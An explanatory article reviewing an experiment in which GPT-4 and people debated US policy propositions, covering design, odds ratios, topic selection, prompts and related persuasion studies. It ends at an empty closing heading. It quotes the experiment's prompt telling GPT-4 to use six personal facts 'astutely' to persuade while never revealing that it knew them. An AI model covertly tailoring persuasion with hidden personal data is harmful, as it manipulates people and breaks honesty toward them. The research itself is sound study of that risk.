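# How Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested GPT-4 against humans in online debates

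## The question and the experimental conditions

Between December 2023 and April 2024, 900 people in the United States debated policy questions in short written exchanges online. Some debated another person, and others debated GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own). Each debate was about one yes-or-no proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and participants rated their agreement with it before and after the debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to test whether GPT-4 is more persuasive than a human opponent in a live exchange, and whether either kind of opponent is more persuasive when given a few facts about the person they are debating.

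The facts were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. "Personalization" here means giving these six facts to the opponent. Robert West, one of the four researchers, explained the motive in *AI’s new power of persuasion*, an account of the study by EPFL, his university in Lausanne. People already worry that they may be talking to a chatbot online without knowing it, and West feared that chatbots could tailor false or misleading stories to each listener more skillfully than a human could. He considered the six facts a poor substitute for what a model could learn about someone from social media.

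### Why earlier work left this open

Most earlier comparisons of language models with people used single pieces of writing. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants read one message supporting a policy, such as a ban on public smoking or assault weapons. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two predecessors of GPT-4, raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale compared with a neutral text. In the two experiments that also included human writers, messages by lay people raised support about as much. Readers could not raise objections for the writer to answer, so these experiments are weak evidence of who would win an argument.

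Live comparisons remained scarce for some time. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, searched the literature up to May 2025 and found seven studies that met their strict criteria for pooling. Four used one-shot messages. Of the three with dialogue, one was the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and the other two tested newer models from Anthropic. The seven studies yielded twelve comparisons between models and people. The model had personal data in only one of these, which also came from Salvi and colleagues.

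The evidence was mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals, which political scientists call microtargeting, makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write advertisements and appeals to suit particular personalities, political leanings or moral values. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people, these messages were more influential than untailored ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used two models to reword political advertisements for people who were more or less open to new experiences. Readers found the versions that matched their own openness slightly more persuasive when ChatGPT had reworded them, but with the older GPT-3 the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

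Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no such advantage in a much larger sample of 8,587 people. Each participant outside a control group read one GPT-4 message of around 200 words. Tailored messages raised support for a policy by 4.83 percentage points over the control group and generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.226). The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Simchon and colleagues asked readers how persuasive an advertisement seemed, as Matz and colleagues did in their first studies, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for the policy itself. Readers can find a message persuasive without changing their own views. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggested that personalization might help more in a dialogue of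 several turns. This is plausible, because an opponent who speaks three times can use what they know about the participant to choose both an opening argument and a reply.

Much larger studies have since taken up both questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI in live conversation against human persuaders who ranged from ordinary online workers to coached elite debaters. On the second question, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and concluded that further training and better prompts increase persuasiveness more than personalization does. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customized nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. Neither of these last two results shows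 whether human persuaders benefit from having personal information about their audience. Salvi and colleagues could test this because they gave people and GPT-4 the same task, with and without that information.

### Twelve conditions

The researchers varied three things independently:

- The opponent was either another person or GPT-4.
- The opponent either received the six facts about the participant or did not.
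- The proposition had low, medium or high topic strength, a measure of how far people's answers to it lay from neutral, on average, in an earlier survey.

The experiment used a 2 × 2 × 3 factorial design, which gives 12 conditions. The researchers held 50 debates in each condition, five on each of its ten propositions. For the main results, they merged the three levels of topic strength, which leaves four kinds of debate: Human–Human, Human–Human (personalized), Human–AI and Human–AI (personalized). The baseline is Human–Human, in which two people debate without personal data.

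Software randomly assigned participants to conditions. If participants had chosen their own opponents, AI enthusiasts might have chosen GPT-4 more often and been more easily persuaded by it, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of that enthusiasm from the quality of GPT-4's arguments. Under random assignment, stubborn people and easily persuaded people are equally likely to land in any given condition, so such differences roughly cancel out in large groups. A statistical test estimates how much of any remaining gap could be due to chance.

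Human–AI differs from the baseline only in who the opponent is. Human–Human (personalized) differs from the baseline only in the information the opponent has, and the same is true of Human–AI (personalized) and Human–AI. The experiment's best-known result compares Human–AI (personalized) with the baseline, which differ in both ways. If GPT-4 with personal data beats a person without it, the reason could be the data, GPT-4's general skill in argument, or both. Only the comparison between the two GPT-4 conditions can separate these explanations, so it matters that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew their earlier claim of a statistically significant difference between those conditions.

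A further claim, that GPT-4 makes better use of personal data than people do, is even harder to establish. It depends on how much more GPT-4 gains from the data than people do. Each gain is a difference between two averages, so the sampling errors of all four averages affect the final figure.

Random assignment supports weaker conclusions about the effect of topic strength. It ensures that the people who debated high-strength propositions resembled those who debated low-strength ones, but the propositions also differ in subject. With ten propositions in each group, some other feature of the topics could explain a difference between groups. Comparing opponents within one level of topic strength is therefore safer than comparing the levels with each other.

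The baseline also limits the comparisons in two ways. First, the human opponents were recruited from the same online pool and not selected for skill, so "more persuasive than a human" means more persuasive than another member of that pool. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, lists weak human opposition among the common shortcomings of research in this area. Second, every condition includes a debate, so the experiment can rank opponents against one another but cannot establish how far a debate moves people compared with having no debate. Hackenburg and Margetts could estimate the full effect of a message because they had a control group that read none.

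### From 600 debates to 750 data points

The study had 12 conditions with 50 debates each, or 600 debates in total. Half were between two people, which required 600 participants, and half were between one person and GPT-4, which required another 300. Although this makes 900 participants, the main analysis uses 750 data points, each consisting of one person's ratings before and after a debate.

| Kind of debate | Debates | People | Data points |
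|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Human (baseline) | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Human–Human (personalized) | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Human–AI | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Human–AI (personalized) | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 900 | 750 |

The missing 150 people all took part in personalized debates between humans. In each of those debates, only one person had the six facts about their opponent. The person without the facts was in the same position as someone debating a personalized GPT-4, so Salvi and colleagues counted that person's change of opinion. The person with the facts fits none of the four kinds of debate. Their opponent argued without personal data, as in the baseline, but nobody in the baseline had read a profile of their opponent. Leaving these people out keeps the conditions comparable, but it halves the number of opinions counted in personalized human debates.

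In the baseline debates, both people were in the same position, so the researchers counted both results. These results are not fully independent, because each person was responding to the other's arguments, and the researchers adjusted their margins of error for such links within a debate. The baseline still supplies twice as many data points as any other kind of debate, which tends to make comparisons with it more precise than comparisons between two of the other three kinds. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, for example, has only 150 people on each side. Salvi and colleagues did not calculate beforehand how many participants they would need to detect an effect of a given size. They note only that their total is similar to those of earlier publications.

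### The plan, the preprint and the article

The researchers preregistered the study on 18 December 2023, filing a dated plan that readers could later check the finished work against. The plan had nine conditions rather than twelve, combining three kinds of debate (Human–Human, Human–AI and Human–AI with personalization) with the three levels of topic strength. Personalized debates between humans were an optional addition, to be run on a sample of the topics if resources allowed. At 50 debates per condition, the nine planned conditions would have required 450 debates and 600 people. The personalized debates between humans account for the other 150 debates and 300 people.

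The team released a preprint, a version published ahead of journal review, in March 2024, before the extra condition was complete. The preprint covered 110 of the 150 personalized human debates. The other 40 would have involved 80 people, which accounts for the difference between the preprint's 820 participants and the article's 900. Both figures still circulate; EPFL's account, for example, describes the smaller sample.

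For the article, Salvi and colleagues completed the condition with personalized human opponents across all 30 propositions and redescribed the experiment as 2 × 2 × 3, which they say made it simpler to explain. They disclosed the change and put the 3 × 3 analysis they had originally planned in the supplement, where they report that it agrees with the main results. The relabelling doesn't affect the comparisons between GPT-4 and the baseline, which were all part of the original plan. The team had already analysed most of the personalized human condition when it collected the remaining debates. Adding data after seeing results can mislead if researchers stop as soon as they get the result they want. Here they stopped at 50 debates, the same number as in every other condition, and personalized human opponents did not differ significantly from the baseline in either version of the paper, so the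 late debates make little difference to the findings.

### Odds and odds ratios

The article gives its main results as changes in odds, which are easy to misread as changes in probability. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

Suppose that 40 of 100 people in one condition end a debate in agreement with their opponent, and 50 of 100 do so in another. The odds are 40/60, or about 0.67, in the first condition and 50/50, or 1, in the second. An odds ratio is one of these divided by the other:

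$$\frac{50/50}{40/60} = 1.5$$

Salvi and colleagues would write this as +50%, because the odds in the second condition are 1.5 times those in the first, although the number of people who agree has risen by only 25%, from 40 to 50. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the conditions, and a ratio below 1 becomes a negative percentage, so 0.8 is written as −20%.

The change in probability that an odds ratio implies depends on the starting probability. The article's headline figure of +81.2%, an odds ratio of 1.812, would raise a probability of 40% to about 55% and a probability of 10% to about 17%. In the experiment, the odds ratio applies to the probability that a participant ends the debate above a given point on a five-point agreement scale, recoded so that higher numbers mean closer to the opponent's side. Few people may reach the top of the scale while many get past its lower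 end, so the same odds ratio can represent different numbers of people at different points.

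## Recruitment, topics and random pairing

Salvi and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research studies for pay. They accepted only adults in the United States because most of the topics concerned American politics. Each person could join only one debate, so nobody gained an advantage through practice. Participants were paid US$3.15 and took a median of 16 minutes, which works out at about US$11.80 an hour.

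Men made up 49.6% of the 900 participants and women 47.7%, with 2.7% recorded as "other". The sample was young, with about 45% under 35 and only 4.8% aged 65 or over, compared with roughly a fifth of American adults. Because participants were randomly assigned, this imbalance doesn't distort comparisons between the conditions, but it does make it less certain that the same differences would appear among Americans in general. The researchers acknowledge that Prolific's workers differ from both the US population and social media users, and may not cover the full range of human skill in persuasion.

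Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), from Science Media Centre Spain, collects their reactions to the study. The computer scientist David Losada called the sample biased and wanted tests in other languages and countries. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, expected the findings to carry over to Spain, which also has heavy internet use and growing polarization. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

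The make-up of the sample would matter more if some groups were much easier to persuade than others. In the study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) made 25 comparisons between groups, such as women with men and retired people with employees. The only significant difference was that Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of greater agreement with their opponents (P = 0.02). With 25 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no groups differed. The comparisons also did not distinguish between human and AI opponents, so GPT-4's advantage over humans could still vary between groups.

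### Discarded debates

The researchers told participants not to use AI tools and read every debate to check. They discarded 20 debates in which someone had clearly used a language model or copied text. The signs included impossibly fast typing, prose in ChatGPT's usual style and matches in a plagiarism checker. They discarded another 13 because someone's answers were empty, unfinished, nonsensical or only a few words long. They reran all 33 debates with new people, so nobody from a discarded debate is among the 900 participants.

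These exclusions came after random assignment, so the people left in each condition may no longer be quite comparable if the exclusions affected one condition more than another. Debates between two people were probably discarded more often than debates with GPT-4, because they had two people who could break the rules instead of one. If everyone had the same chance of breaking the rules, about 22 of the 33 discarded debates would have been between two people and 11 with GPT-4.

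It is hard to tell which way these exclusions would push the results. Discarding people who wrote almost nothing removes weak human opponents, while discarding people who pasted in text from ChatGPT may remove strong ones. The researchers were not blind to the conditions, so they could have known which kind of debate they were judging. But they discarded only about 5% of all debates, so any bias is likely to be small. Cheating that they missed would probably have narrowed the gap between human opponents and GPT-4 by making them more alike.

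### From 60 topics to 30

The team began with 60 candidate propositions, drawn from sources such as the website ProCon.org and practice topics for American school debaters. It applied four criteria:

- Participants should understand the proposition easily.
- They should be able to think quickly of reasons for both sides.
- The proposition should be broad enough for them to concentrate on whatever aspect they care about.
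- It should be non-trivial and divide opinion reasonably well.

The team excluded a question about keeping the filibuster, a US Senate practice that lets a minority hold up votes, because it was too technical. They also excluded whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because arguing about it requires data and research. The experiment was therefore mostly about policies and values. It didn't test how well GPT-4 would persuade people of a factual falsehood, and it left out the topics on which a model's factual knowledge might have helped it most.

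In November 2023, 60 US residents rated the candidate propositions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They scored each proposition from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. Each person rated 20 propositions, and the researchers planned to collect 20 ratings for each proposition. They also asked raters whether people should work twenty months a year, and replaced anyone who did not disagree.

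Two formulas summarize the agreement ratings. If $A_{it}$ is rater $i$'s agreement with topic $t$, and $N$ is the number of raters, the strength of the topic is the average distance of the ratings from 3, the neutral answer:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |3 - A_{it}|$$

Unanimity is the absolute difference between the number of people who agree and the number who disagree:

$$U_t = \big|\,(\text{raters with } A_{it} > 3) - (\text{raters with } A_{it} < 3)\,\big|$$

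A topic can score higher on strength when raters hold strong opposing views than when they all hold the same mild view. Suppose that four of 20 raters choose each of the five answers. Their distances from neutral are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so strength, the average distance, is 1.2. Eight people agree and eight disagree, so unanimity is 0. If all 20 had answered "agree" instead, strength would be 1 and unanimity would be 20.

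The researchers removed the 10 topics with the highest unanimity, then the 20 of the remaining 50 that raters had found least debatable. They ranked the final 30 by strength and divided them into low, medium and high groups of ten.

Some fairly one-sided topics passed the filter. In the ratings the team published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and AI models, 13 of 16 raters wanted more regulations to ensure fair elections and only one was opposed. Topics have between 16 and 20 published ratings, which affects the filter because unanimity is measured as a difference between head counts. A topic with 16 ratings gets a lower score than one with 20 for the same percentage split, so it is more likely to stay in.

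### Weak strength groups

The article describes strength as a guide to how controversial a topic is and how easily people's opinions on it can be swayed. The published ratings give reason to doubt this:

| Proposition | Ratings | Strength | Unanimity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | 16 | 0.94 | 2 | Low |
| Should the death penalty be legal? | 18 | 1.00 | 7 | Low |
| Should there be mandatory quotas for women in leadership positions? | 18 | 1.00 | 3 | Medium |
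| Should there be standardized testing in schools? | 16 | 1.13 | 12 | Medium |
| Should students have to wear school uniforms? | 20 | 1.15 | 12 | High |
| Should governments have the right to censor the internet? | 16 | 1.50 | 6 | High |

School uniforms were in the high group. Abortion and the death penalty were in the low group, even though they are among the most contested issues in American politics. Only one of the 16 people who rated the abortion question chose an extreme answer, while seven of the 20 who rated the uniforms question strongly agreed that students should have to wear them.

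Because there were so few raters, chance strongly affected how the topics were grouped. Four topics tied at a strength of exactly 1.00, but three went into the low group and one into the medium group. If one rater's answer on uniforms had been one point less favourable, that topic would have dropped below standardized testing and into the medium group. The uniforms score has a standard error of about 0.16, so a different set of 20 raters could easily have produced a score that much higher or lower, a shift larger than the medium group's entire range of 0.125.

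The raters' average agreement was also above neutral for 29 of the 30 topics, including government censorship of the internet. Some of this may be acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement whatever its content. Such answers raise a topic's strength score, so a moderately high score doesn't necessarily mean that people held firm views.

In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues compared the groups with the strength of opinion debaters reported just before their debates, and found that the two "correlate very poorly". Some mismatch is unavoidable, because people differ on any topic and an average can't predict each person's view. But the groups also had a negligible effect on whether participants changed their answers, and a participant's own starting position was a much better predictor. People who began with a moderate opinion were more likely to change their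 answer than people who began neutral, while people with a strong opinion were about as likely to change as neutral people. Differences in results between the groups, such as the loss of a significant GPT-4 advantage on high-strength topics, are therefore poor evidence about people with strong opinions.

The main comparisons do not depend on the grouping. Every proposition came up equally often with each kind of opponent, so GPT-4 could not have gained from easier topics.

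### Pairing every five minutes

Participants began with the survey that supplied the six personal facts. Every five minutes, the software randomly assigned everyone who had finished it to conditions and found them opponents, matching people assigned to a human debate with others in the queue. It then drew a proposition for each pair and decided at random who would argue PRO (in favour) and who would argue CON (against). Participants gave their first rating before they knew their side, so their side could not influence it.

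Because a debate between two people takes two participants, anyone who joined was twice as likely to meet a person as to meet GPT-4. This creates no bias, since the odds were the same for everyone. The last 40 personalized debates between humans were a small exception to random assignment. The team ran them after filling the other conditions, so the 80 people in them could not have been assigned to any other condition. If these people differed from those who joined over the winter, the difference would affect the results for personalized human opponents, but not the comparisons between GPT-4 and the baseline.

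Assigning sides at random made it easier to pair participants. If everyone had defended their own view, the software would have had to find two people who disagreed about the same proposition within the same five minutes. It would often have failed on topics where most people held the same view, such as election rules. GPT-4 can take either side at any time, so anyone could still have debated it. The human debates, however, would have included only people for whom the software could find a partner, and these people might have differed from those who debated GPT-4.

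The drawback of assigning sides at random is that the debates are less like ordinary persuasion, in which people usually defend their own views against someone who disagrees. Some participants already held their opponent's view when the debate began, so they had little or no room to move towards it.

### Arguing for a view one does not hold

Because sides were assigned at random, many of the human opponents had to defend a position they rejected or did not care about, and may have done it badly. If GPT-4 argues equally well for either side, part of its advantage over them could come from this handicap and would shrink against people who believed what they wrote.

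GPT-4 may have the same problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that language models, too, were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched what the paper calls their true beliefs. Assigning sides at random could therefore have weakened both kinds of opponent. The objection holds only if it weakened people more than GPT-4 in this experiment, which nobody has measured.

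Salvi and colleagues tried to answer this objection with two checks. First, they added the opponent's own prior agreement to their statistical model to see whether opponents who believed in their side were more persuasive, and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). An earlier version of this check in the preprint, limited to debates between humans, also found no significant effect (P = 0.18), and the estimate was in the opposite direction to the one the objection predicts. Neither result suggests that sincere opponents did better, but the sample may have been too small to detect a real effect.

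For the second check, they kept only opponents who already held the view they were arguing for, and repeated the main analysis. Personalized GPT-4 still beat the human baseline, with odds of greater agreement 122.8% higher (P = 0.03). This estimate is larger than the 81.2% for the full sample, whereas the objection implies it should be smaller, but it is imprecise because the restriction left few debates. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from +6.2% to +367.3%. If a participant would otherwise have had a 40% chance of ending above a given point on the scale, the low end of that range would raise the chance to about 41% and the high end to about 76%.

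The interval is wide enough to include the full-sample estimate, half of it and four times it. The check is some evidence that GPT-4's advantage does not come entirely from insincere opponents, but even that evidence is fragile because the lower limit is so close to zero. We can't tell from it whether sincere opponents would have narrowed the gap. Salvi and colleagues listed no change to either check in their 2026 correction.

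The researchers took the two results to suggest that people can defend an assigned position "with great credibility". The data don't support a claim that strong, and the researchers acknowledge that the restricted sample is small. They propose a new experiment that pairs people who actually disagree. For a fair comparison between human and GPT-4 opponents, GPT-4 would also have to debate only participants who disagree with its assigned side.

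## The debate stages and the two kinds of opponent

Once the software had found a participant an opponent and drawn a proposition, the debate ran to a timetable. Salvi and colleagues built the website with Empirica, software for experiments in which several people interact live. A participant went through these steps:

| Step | Time | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Own pace | Gave the six personal facts |
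| Screening | 1 minute | Rated agreement with the proposition, and how much they had thought about it before |
| Opening | 4 minutes | Made their main arguments for the assigned side |
| Rebuttal | 3 minutes | Responded to the opponent's opening |
| Conclusion | 3 minutes | Answered the opponent's rebuttal or repeated earlier points |
| Exit survey | Own pace | Rated agreement again, and guessed whether the opponent was a human or an AI |
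| Debriefing | Own pace | Learned who the opponent was |

The three middle stages are a simplified version of competitive academic debate. Both sides wrote their openings before reading each other's, so participants began by arguing against the view their opponent was about to defend. The researchers suspect that people partly persuaded themselves this way. The opponent then had two chances to respond to what the participant had written.

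The researchers told participants to be as persuasive as possible and not to worry about spotting an AI. They wanted to stop people from treating the debate as a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. But participants also learned from the instruction that their opponent might be an AI, which people usually don't know when they argue with a stranger online.

### How the researchers ran GPT-4

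The AI opponent was gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Salvi and colleagues include the full prompts, the written instructions the software sent to the model at each stage, in their preprint. In the opening prompt, they told GPT-4 to pretend to be in an online debate and gave it the topic and its side. They asked for one or two sentences, banned greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen", and told the model not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The rebuttal prompt contained the participant's opening and an instruction to reply to its main points. The last prompt contained the participant's rebuttal and an instruction to write a closing argument. Both repeated the limit of one or two sentences.

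In the personalized condition, the opening prompt also listed the six facts about the participant, with "important!" next to political orientation. It told GPT-4 to use the information "astutely" to write arguments more likely to convince this opponent, but never to mention the facts or reveal that it knew them. The later prompts didn't repeat the list, but their wording ("again", "your original Opening argument") suggests that GPT-4 could still see the earlier part of the exchange.

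This extra text also contained the prompts' only instruction to persuade anyone. Without personalization, the researchers asked GPT-4 to argue for its side and answer its opponent's points, which a model could do without trying to change the opponent's mind. The two GPT-4 conditions therefore differ in the stated goal as well as in the six facts, and any gap between them could come from either. A cleaner comparison would have told GPT-4 to persuade in both conditions, as human opponents were told throughout.

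Human opponents in the personalized condition could see the same six facts, but they had only four minutes to write an opening. In that time they had to read the profile, guess what might appeal to, say, a retired Republican with a college degree, think of a suitable argument for a side they might not believe in, and type it. GPT-4 could take in the whole profile at once without losing writing time. The researchers acknowledge that the time limits may have hurt human opponents with personal data most of all. That these opponents did not beat the baseline therefore shows little about what a canvasser could do with the same profile and an afternoon to prepare.

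### Differences in writing style

Salvi and colleagues compared the texts using LIWC-22, a program that counts words in linguistic and psychological categories and computes summary scores, such as one for analytical thinking. They also calculated each text's Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. GPT-4's texts scored much higher than people's on analytical thinking. People wrote longer texts that were easier to read, with more uses of "I" and "you".

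Salvi and colleagues also looked for social signals and persuasive strategies. GPT-4 relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge, while people told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponent.

The prompts account for some of these differences. GPT-4 wrote less because the researchers limited it to one or two sentences a stage, and it rarely wrote "you" because they told it not to address its opponent first. The prompts may also explain part of the difference in reading ease, although the article doesn't include this explanation. A writer who has to fit an argument into two sentences tends to write long ones, and long sentences lower the Flesch score.

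The reliance on logic and facts is more likely to be GPT-4's own habit, since no prompt asked for evidence or an analytical tone, though the request to be "very concise and straight to the point" leaves little room for a story. The researchers suggest that other prompts could make GPT-4 write more like its human opponents and perhaps make it more persuasive. They didn't test such prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the analytical style helped or hurt GPT-4's persuasiveness.

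GPT-4's texts had much the same style scores with and without the six facts, and so did those of human opponents. The researchers suspect that personalization worked through the choice of issues instead. For example, GPT-4 could argue for a basic income by promising less bureaucracy to a conservative and less poverty to a progressive, and a word-counting program might score the two texts alike. Testing this would require coding which arguments each participant received and seeing whether they varied with the profile. The test matters less since the 2026 correction, because there may be no difference between the two GPT-4 conditions to explain.

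### Who recognized GPT-4

About three in four of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly said afterwards that their opponent had been an AI. People who had debated a human identified their opponent correctly only 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 56.7%), no better than chance. Participants tended to think that easy-to-read texts were written by humans (P = 0.04).

Many participants suspected that their opponent was an AI, whether or not it was. About 216 of the 450 participants in debates between humans whose opinions counted thought they had argued with a machine, as did about 225 of the 300 who faced GPT-4. Guesses of "AI" were therefore right only about half the time, while guesses of "human" were right about three-quarters of the time.

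Participants who believed they had faced an AI moved further towards their opponent's side than those who believed they had faced a person. Their odds of greater agreement were 37.4% higher (95% confidence interval +3.0% to +83.3%, P = 0.03). This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest that the causation could run in either direction. People may find it easier to concede a point when they believe their opponent isn't human. Or unusually well-written arguments may have both persuaded participants and led them to conclude that their opponent was an AI.

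If the belief itself makes people more willing to concede, GPT-4 would gain an advantage that had nothing to do with its arguments. A rough calculation suggests that the advantage would be small. About 75% of people facing GPT-4 believed that they were debating an AI, compared with 48% of people facing a human, a gap of 27 percentage points. Suppose that the belief caused the entire 37.4% increase. Spread over a gap of that size, it would raise GPT-4's odds by only about 9%:

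$$1.374^{0.27} \approx 1.09$$

Even the top of the confidence interval, +83.3%, would yield only about 18%. Personalized GPT-4's measured advantage over the baseline was 81.2%.

The researchers' own check supports the same conclusion. When they added participants' guesses to the statistical model, the estimate for personalized GPT-4 fell only to +70.2% (95% confidence interval +17.8% to +146.0%). They concluded that the advantage had more to do with AI's ability to generate better arguments. The check isn't strong enough to establish this, because participants guessed after the debate. The quality of the arguments may have influenced their guesses, and adjusting for something the opponent has already influenced can distort the estimate. The check also doesn't show which feature of GPT-4's texts made the difference.

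### Changing only the label

A better test gives everyone the same kind of opponent and varies only what they believe about it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes such experiments, which he and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model instructed to argue against the participant's initial position wrote the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

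Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said it had no real opinions or only fixed ones. Someone who doesn't argue back also comes up with fewer reasons to keep their own view.

This may apply less to the debates with GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues required every participant to write a rebuttal, whoever they thought would read it, and discarded debates in which someone wrote only a few words. Participants could have put less effort into arguing with a suspected machine, but they still had to answer its points. People may also concede more readily on when to exercise than on abortion or the death penalty.

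Other label experiments have produced conflicting results. Stanford (2025) describes studies in which everyone read the same message opposing their view on a policy, and those who believed an AI had written it were more receptive to the opposing position. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also tested written messages and found no loss of persuasiveness from the label. In conversations about health-related conspiracy theories, however, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that participants saw an opponent labelled as AI as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom than one labelled as human. The label made no significant difference to how much they argued back (P = 0.06), which counts against Tomaino's explanation, at least for such beliefs.

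*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the dialogues worked even when people perceived the AI as human. Together, these studies make it unlikely that GPT-4 won only because people recognized it, but they don't settle how much recognition helped in these debates. Measuring that would require repeating the experiment and telling participants at random, truthfully or not, whether their opponent was a human or an AI. Salvi and colleagues propose a version in which participants know their opponent's identity from the start.

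### How strong were the human opponents?

The human opponents earned a flat fee, and the article reports no bonus for persuading anyone. They didn't know the topic in advance and had no chance to look up evidence or practice. Their arguments are therefore a fair sample of what a stranger might write in a hurry, but they don't tell us much about how persuasive people can be when they want to win.

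People wrote more than GPT-4 despite the short stages, but they lacked time to think. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences, which was also a handicap. The article gives no way to measure whether the time limit hurt people more than the sentence limit hurt GPT-4.

In later experiments, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues gave human persuaders more reason to try by offering them a bonus for success, but a language model was still more persuasive (*When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, 2025, revised in 2026). However, the task was different, as persuaders tried to steer quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The bonus was also modest, at £10 for the most persuasive tenth, so most persuaders could expect to gain nothing from extra effort.

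The 2026 study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offered the same £10 bonus to one group of ordinary online workers in the United Kingdom, and added groups with more skill, money and preparation. The last column of the table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect (points) |
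|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | About 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
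| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | About 16 hours' paid research, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After coaching, they had about twice the effect of random workers, who are the closest match to the human opponents in the GPT-4 debates. A skilled human baseline would therefore have been much harder to beat, and GPT-4's advantage might have shrunk or disappeared.

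The newer AI models beat every group in the table, but they had an advantage in length and speed that GPT-4 lacked. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. To see how much this mattered, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and steered its average length towards 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The professional canvassers never faced the slowed AI, so this result applies only to the coached debaters.

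Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to short turns, and replying faster did not earn it extra ones. It wrote less than its human opponents, so it can't have beaten them by writing more. It may have put more facts into each sentence, which would fit the text analysis, but nobody has counted the claims in those debates.

The slowed AI did about as well as coached champions, whose effect was twice that of random workers. This suggests that an AI limited to human length and speed can still outdo untrained strangers, even if it can't outdo the best-prepared debaters. The comparison is indirect, because the slowed AI and the random workers took part in different studies within the project. The models were also newer than GPT-4, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information, so the result makes GPT-4's advantage more plausible without confirming its size.

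### Debates between anonymous strangers

The format was unlike most arguments people have. Participants couldn't interrupt, ask a quick question, change the subject or leave without giving up the task. They didn't know their opponent's name, reputation or past behaviour, and had no relationship to protect. A friend or a doctor might persuade them in ways that neither kind of opponent could. Participants also had to write their own case, which took up time that a reader on social media might spend weighing the other side's argument or reading something else.

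Salvi and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, not a realistic measure of GPT-4's persuasiveness on real platforms. Both kinds of opponent debated in the same artificial format, so they can still be compared, but the format limits where the result applies. The rules may favour GPT-4 because human opponents can't build trust over weeks, but they may also favour humans by limiting GPT-4 to three very short texts.

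Persuading people outside a paid study also requires getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong results in experiments have not carried over to the real world, where he finds no evidence of AI persuasion. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because covert persuasion is hard to observe. But his argument fits the fact that researchers paid people in these experiments to stay until the end of the conversation, while someone who meets a chatbot in a comment thread can close the page after its first sentence.

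## Measuring opinion change and what the comparisons showed

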